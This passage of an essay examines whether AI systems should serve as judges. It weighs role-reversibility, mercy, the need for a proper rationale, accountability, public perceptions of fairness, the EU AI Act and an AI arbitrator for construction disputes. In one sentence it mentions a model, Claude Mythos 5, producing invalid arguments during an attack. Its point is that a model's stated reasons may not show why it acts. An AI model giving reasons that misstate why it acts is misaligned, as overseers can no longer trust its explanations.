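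The war-crimes appeal shows a weakness in the test, because a panel that read only the federal judges' opinions would not have noticed that their decisions varied with how likeable the defendant was. Volokh also suggests checking AI judges by changing a detail, such as a witness's race, and seeing whether the result changes. This is easier with a program than with a person, because the program can be run on the second version of the case with no memory of the first.

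### Open to the same judgement

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) expect objections based on AI's mistakes to weaken as the technology improves. They look for a reason to keep human judges that would hold even if machines judged better, and find it in role-reversibility, the principle that whoever judges others should be subject to judgment in the same way.

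Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the criminal jury. A juror who convicts a stranger of dangerous driving also drives under the same law, and could one day be the defendant while the stranger sits on the jury. They say this gives the decision a "there but for the grace of god" quality and makes punishment something citizens impose on themselves. They concede that juries did not arise for this reason. An AI juror has nothing comparable at stake, so they would accept robot judges only once there are robot defendants. A Jotwell review of their article treats this as an issue of human dignity, because a machine cannot experience punishment as a person does.

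Human judges often fail to satisfy the principle too. A citizen who orders a foreigner's deportation cannot be deported, and no youth court judge can be tried as a child. The director of GH's bank could in theory miss three payments on an overdraft, but someone with a large salary has little reason to worry about it. Perhaps it is enough that a judge lives under the same legal system and could have had a different life. That makes the principle easier to satisfy, but such a remote risk may not make a judge any more careful.

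In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves more substantive ends. With human judges, we may need role-reversibility to achieve those ends. With AI judges, one may be present without the other, so we have to check separately whether the ends are met.

Having judges who could be judged themselves plausibly encourages restraint, because people who might face a punishment have a motive not to make it cruel. An AI judge that gains nothing from cruelty may not need that motive. The arrangement may also protect equal standing, by ensuring that nobody belongs to a class that judges and is never judged. An AI judge might even help with this, because no citizen would judge another.

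Somebody would still choose the system, though. A state might send people who cannot afford a lawyer to an AI court and keep human judges for everyone else. The officials who set this up would never face the AI court themselves. Requiring legislators and officials to use the same courts as everybody else would solve this, even if the AI could not be sent to prison.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would probably not be satisfied, because they present role-reversibility as a duty, whatever its results. But they then need to explain what a defendant loses if an invulnerable judge treats him correctly and with restraint, in a court that everyone has to use. In their later work, they answer that he loses mercy.

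### Does mercy need a vulnerable judge?

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* that role-reversibility "facilitates mercy", that a humane legal system depends on mercy, and that mercy is "impossible, even in principle, to automate". Brennan-Marquez made a milder claim in a February 2026 lecture, reported in UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argued that mercy will be "far harder to automate" than justice because justice gives people what they deserve, while mercy is undeserved by definition and legal rules cannot fully explain it.

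The milder claim is easier to defend. If no rule captures mercy, nobody can program one, but language models learn from examples and do not need a rule. Under the definition, GH is also not asking for mercy. Her partner's coercion excuses her, so removing the default would be justice. If she had spent the money on a holiday and the bank let her off, that would be mercy.

The philosophical literature on mercy gives little support to the idea that a merciful person must be vulnerable. In *Mercy*, the legal scholar Adam Perry develops a definition from cases. You show someone mercy if you could treat them harshly or leniently, nobody else can effectively control your choice, and you are set on being harsh but then change your mind and choose leniency in order to benefit them. A parent who has always helped a difficult son and does so again shows love, not mercy, because the outcome was never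 in doubt.

Perry's definition does not require compassion. After the siege of Calais in the 1340s, Edward III ordered the execution of six leading citizens, then spared them when his queen begged him to, out of concern for her rather than for them. In 2011 Ameneh Bahrami, an Iranian woman whom a rejected suitor had blinded with acid, was entitled to have him blinded in return but stopped the punishment at almost the last second. Her stated reasons included the attention of the world, and Perry finds no sign in them of pity for her attacker.

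Mercy doesn't require vulnerability either. Edward had nothing to fear from the six men, who were at his mercy because his power was unchecked. Perry notes that this kind of power is hard to reconcile with equal citizenship, because people who need a pardon have to humble themselves before whoever can grant it. That is awkward for Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, who defend role-reversibility as a form of democratic equality and also want it to produce mercy. They can still say that people who could imagine themselves on trial are more often merciful. This may be true, but it is a claim about human psychology that researchers would have to test.

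If vulnerability isn't necessary, discretion might be enough. Perry discusses the case of Sharanda Jones, whom a Texas court convicted of conspiracy to distribute cocaine in 1999. It was her first offence, it involved no violence, and there was no physical evidence that she ever handled the drug. Prosecutors argued that she deserved a longer sentence because she had led the conspiracy and lied to the court by denying her guilt. The judge gave her life without parole. In 2015 President Obama cut her sentence to the 16 years she had served.

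Perry says that if the judge had chosen 16 years at the start, the sentence would have been just but not merciful. The judge could choose between sentences, but he had to consider certain factors and ignore others, and an appeal court could step in if he did not, whereas a president may consider or ignore anything. Menashe (2021) disagrees in *Should We Be Merciful to the Merciless*, arguing that judges can show mercy in sentencing without losing their impartiality, because analytical reasoning is sometimes not enough.

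An AI judge could pass the lenient sentence on either view. But mercy in Perry's strict sense requires an intention to benefit someone and a change of mind, and philosophers dispute whether a language model can have either. A program that released one prisoner in a hundred at random would have discretion of a sort, but no one would call it merciful. Mercy in this sense also requires power that nobody else controls, so the more control an AI judge's makers have over it, the less able it is to be merciful. Few people would want an AI system that could free or imprison people for its own reasons, with no possibility of appeal.

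That loss is smaller than it seems, because many legal systems already keep mercy outside the courtroom. Perry points out that Obama had probably never thought about Jones before her petition, so the government changed its position without Obama changing his mind. A government could do the same if an AI court passed the first sentence and a president or pardons board reduced it. The argument from mercy is therefore a good reason to leave the power to pardon with people, but a weaker reason to have a person pass every sentence, although pardons come late, as Jones found, and most prisoners never get one.

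### The right outcome for the right reason

In a second article, *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) raises a different objection to AI judges, arguing that a court decision needs a proper rationale as well as a correct outcome, and that no AI system of the present kind can supply that rationale.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi's argument begins with two imaginary creatures. A Martian knows the position of every particle in the universe and can work out what ruling a human judge would have printed, down to the marks on the paper. A "syntax monster" predicts the same ruling, word for word, from statistical patterns in all existing texts. People appoint both as judges, and both order Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. When Tom asks why, the Martian's true answer is about particles and forces, and the monster's is about which words tend to follow which. Neither answer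 is even an attempt to justify making Tom pay. A human judge whose only explanation was that she had missed lunch would be no better. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably laugh and leave.

The printed ruling contains good legal reasons, but the creature predicted them as part of the ruling and did not base its decision on them. In other jobs this would not matter. An economist's market forecast already rests on correlations, so the creature could write it just as well.

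According to Ebrahimi Afrouzi, every AI system that learns from data is in the monster's position, however accurate it becomes. The standard that these systems fail is deliberately low. Even a judge who mechanically applies a bad rule meets it, because "there is a rule that says so" is at least an attempt at justification. The argument also applies to lending. If a bank has to justify refusing GH a mortgage, a correlation is the wrong kind of reason, even if the refusal is correct.

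Volokh had already argued the opposite with two imaginary AI judges. Judge Hal applies programmed legal rules, while Judge Robby generates millions of possible opinions and picks one by comparing them all with the precedents. If expert readers find that Robby's opinions follow the law more closely than Hal's, Volokh sees no reason to care that only Hal "really" follows rules. Human judges often cannot tell why they reached a decision either, and offer explanations that they hope will persuade.

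Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that a justification added afterwards does not change what a decision was based on. This matters most in hard cases, where the law allows several outcomes and none is right in advance. An outcome is then right partly because it came from a proper process of weighing reasons. This is the best part of the argument, because in such cases Volokh's panel has no correct answer to look for and can only say which opinion it prefers.

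It is harder to settle whether the argument also counts against human judges. The judges in the war-crimes appeal seem to have decided partly on a basis that they did not disclose. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that if human judges also lack a proper rationale, that discredits the courts but does not answer the objection to AI. Ebrahimi Afrouzi adds that a judge whose thoughts are caused by neurons can still reason, because reasoning happens at a higher level than neurons.

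The first reply is logically sound but not much help to a government that has to appoint somebody. If both candidates fail the standard, the government will have to choose between them on other grounds, such as accuracy and cost. The second reply raises the question of why, if reasons can exist at a higher level than neurons, they can't also exist at a higher level than a model's arithmetic. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that mental processes cannot be reduced to the physical processes beneath them, while an algorithm can be reduced to the activity of its circuits. This claim is contested in the philosophy of mind, a field Ebrahimi Afrouzi otherwise tries to stay out of in the article.

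Experiments on language models narrow the disagreement but don't end it. When models answered questions about a character's beliefs, they relied on the paragraph that established the belief. A legal model might similarly change its verdict whenever researchers removed the excuse from the file or altered the rule that makes it an excuse. To many people, that would look like deciding for a reason. Ebrahimi Afrouzi could reply that the syntax monster would pass the same test, because it predicts what a human judge would do, and a human judge would also have ruled differently on the altered file. The remaining dispute is whether reliably tracking the right reasons is the same as acting on them. Those who think it is should still want the test, because a model's stated reasons can be poor evidence of why it acts, as the invalid arguments that Claude Mythos 5 produced during its attack show.

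Ebrahimi Afrouzi worries most about the objection that jurors vote in secret, may have different reasons, and explain nothing. One reply is that juries decide only facts, which need no moral or legal rationale, but then AI systems could serve as jurors. Another is that each juror has a rationale even if the verdict as a whole has none. Ebrahimi Afrouzi is not sure that either reply works, and is prepared to limit the argument to trials without a jury. The argument would then leave out many of the most serious criminal cases.

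### Finding the facts and answering for the decision

Both creatures receive a finished file, but a trial judge helps to create it by hearing witnesses, noticing what they leave out and asking about it. Their answers can change which legal rule matters, which then gives the judge new questions to ask.

Assuming an equally skilled AI judge sets aside the doubt that any language model understands people well enough to judge them. People are also poor at detecting lies, so the human standard is lower than courts tend to think. Volokh proposes testing fact-finding with recorded testimony from cases where decisive evidence later revealed the truth. This would measure how well a judge weighs answers but not how well the judge asks questions, so a fair comparison would also have to let both the human and the AI judge question live witnesses.

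An equally skilled AI judge would still lack personal responsibility for its decisions. A human judge decides in the name of the state, signs the reasons and has to answer for them. A judge who takes bribes can go to prison, and a careless one may suffer in reputation. An AI system can be corrected or switched off, but this doesn't hold anyone responsible. A court that used one would need a named person who accepts responsibility for the system's decisions and has enough time and authority to refuse to sign them.

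### From equitable to codified justice

AI judges might also change what people want from a court. The legal scholars Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman predicted in 2019 that AI would shift legal values from equitable justice, which leaves room for moral judgement about the particular case, to codified justice, which emphasizes standard treatment. They expected the shift to reinforce itself, because AI courts would offer speed and an appearance of impartiality, and people would come to value these more, which would make AI courts more appealing.

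In a draft that Volokh quotes, Re and Solow-Niederman called it an "open question" whether anyone could write code for equitable correction of the kind Aristotle described. Language models have made that question less pressing, because nobody has to write the code. The prediction about values has held up better, since anyone who counts GPT-5's perfect record on the choice-of-law question as a win over the judges has already begun to treat discretion as error.

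People can codify justice without computers, as they did in the sentencing guidelines that helped to put Sharanda Jones in prison for life. But data can make a system harsher in ways that nobody intends. Ebrahimi Afrouzi describes research by Balagopalan and colleagues, who compared two ways of labelling social media posts. People were more lenient when asked whether a post broke a rule against hate speech than when asked whether it contained hate speech. A model trained on the second kind of label therefore flags posts that people would have let pass. A court system might make the same mistake if it trained a model on whether defendants had missed a hearing, rather than on whether a judge had thought it right to act.

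Simon (2026), in *Navigating the Tension Between the Rule of Law and Judicial Discretion*, argues that human trial judges are worth keeping even if robots could treat all like cases alike. Simon expects courts without them to lose procedural justice, equitable problem-solving and the gradual development of the law. But an AI judge as good as a person could solve problems equitably too. The development of the law is a better objection, because different judges try different answers to a new question and appeal courts can compare them. Volokh notes that a single program might decide all the cases in a jurisdiction, and worries about it being hacked. Its ordinary errors would spread just as widely, and there would be no rival decisions to reveal them. A government could run several models, but then defendants with identical cases would again get different results, which AI judges were supposed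 to prevent.

### Do people find AI judges less fair?

People who distrust a court may be less willing to obey it, so perceptions of fairness matter even when they are mistaken. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), by the legal scholars Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, reports two experiments in which participants read about legal proceedings before a human or an AI judge and rated how fair they were. Participants rated the AI proceedings as less fair.

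The AI judge's ratings rose when the parties got a hearing and when the decision was easier to understand. With these improvements, an AI judge could be rated as highly as a human judge who offered neither. This comparison is useful for a court that has no time for hearings but could provide them by machine. It doesn't show that a hearing fully closes the gap between AI and human judges, because human judges can also hold hearings and make their decisions easier to understand.

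Surprisingly, the gap had more to do with doubts about whether the AI judge would be accurate and consider the case thoroughly than with doubts about whether it would let the parties speak or understand their point of view. If that is right, people may object more to a judge they expect to be bad at the job than to one that isn't human, and proof that an AI judge is equally skilled should remove much of the objection.

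*Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms* (Gizem Yalcin and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments in which people recognised that an algorithm would be cheaper and faster but still trusted human judges more. Their trust in algorithms was especially low when a case was emotionally complicated. An AI judge would therefore have most trouble winning acceptance in a family dispute or a plea like GH's, however skilled it was.

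All these participants were rating imaginary courts, and most had no experience of a capable AI judge. Opinions may change with familiarity. Volokh cites American polls in which approval of in vitro fertilisation rose from 26% in 1969 to 60% in 1978, the year the first such baby was born. Opinions of AI judges could also worsen if an AI court made a notorious mistake. And a high rating would not prove that a court was fair, just as a high rating for compassion does not prove that a chatbot has helped.

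### What the law allows now

The European Union's AI Act does not ban AI judges outright, but it classes systems as high-risk if they help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. Similar systems used in arbitration and other forms of dispute resolution are also high-risk. Purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments, are not. The Act's preamble adds that AI may support judges but must not replace them, and that a human must make the final decision.

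Developers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, check the quality of their data and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems such as those used in courts or to assess people's creditworthiness. Someone in GH's position in France or Germany will therefore have to wait for this protection.

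Since 2 February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or an assessment of their personality. The ban resembles the American rule against using character to prove what someone did, although it concerns future crimes rather than past ones. The police may still use AI to support a human assessment that rests on objective facts linked to a crime, and the ban does not specify how much weight personality may have alongside those facts.

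Guidance for judges similarly distinguishes between using AI to help them and using it to replace them. Interim guidance for the US federal courts from July 2025 warns against delegating core judicial functions to AI, including deciding cases. In England and Wales, the October 2025 guidance accepts AI for tasks such as summarising text but does not recommend it for legal research or analysis, and judges are personally responsible for everything produced in their name. UNESCO's December 2025 guidelines for courts also treat AI as an aid to human judges.

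Arbitration has gone further, as Volokh expected. People who sign a contract can agree in advance on who will settle their disputes, so they can choose an AI arbitrator long before the public would accept an AI judge. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced one for construction disputes in which the parties agree to a decision based on documents alone. It summarises each side's claims, lets the parties check the summaries for accuracy, and drafts a decision. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and signs it.

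This is a cautious place to begin, because disputes between builders over an invoice rarely call for mercy or depend on anyone's character. Checking whether the system has understood the parties also gives them something like a hearing. But the arbitrator's final signature is only as reliable as their review of the draft. Ebrahimi Afrouzi warns that a human who sincerely reconsiders every case makes the AI's decision redundant, while one who is tired or overworked will be tempted to approve whatever it has written. The association could find out which is happening by occasionally giving its arbitrators a draft with a serious mistake in it.

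Cost will do much to determine whether courts use AI judges. The Nation (2026) quotes Stephanos Bibas, a federal appeals judge, who believes that AI can make legal help far cheaper and so "democratize justice". The magazine itself argues that private companies are building these systems for profit, and that nobody can examine or challenge their hidden reasoning on appeal. Ebrahimi Afrouzi adds that courts are slow because governments underfund them, so governments have partly created the choice between a long wait and an AI judge. That is true, but it does not help people who are already waiting. Someone like GH, who cannot pay a lawyer and may wait years for a hearing, might sensibly prefer a careful AI decision now, provided she can still appeal to a person who has time to read her letter.
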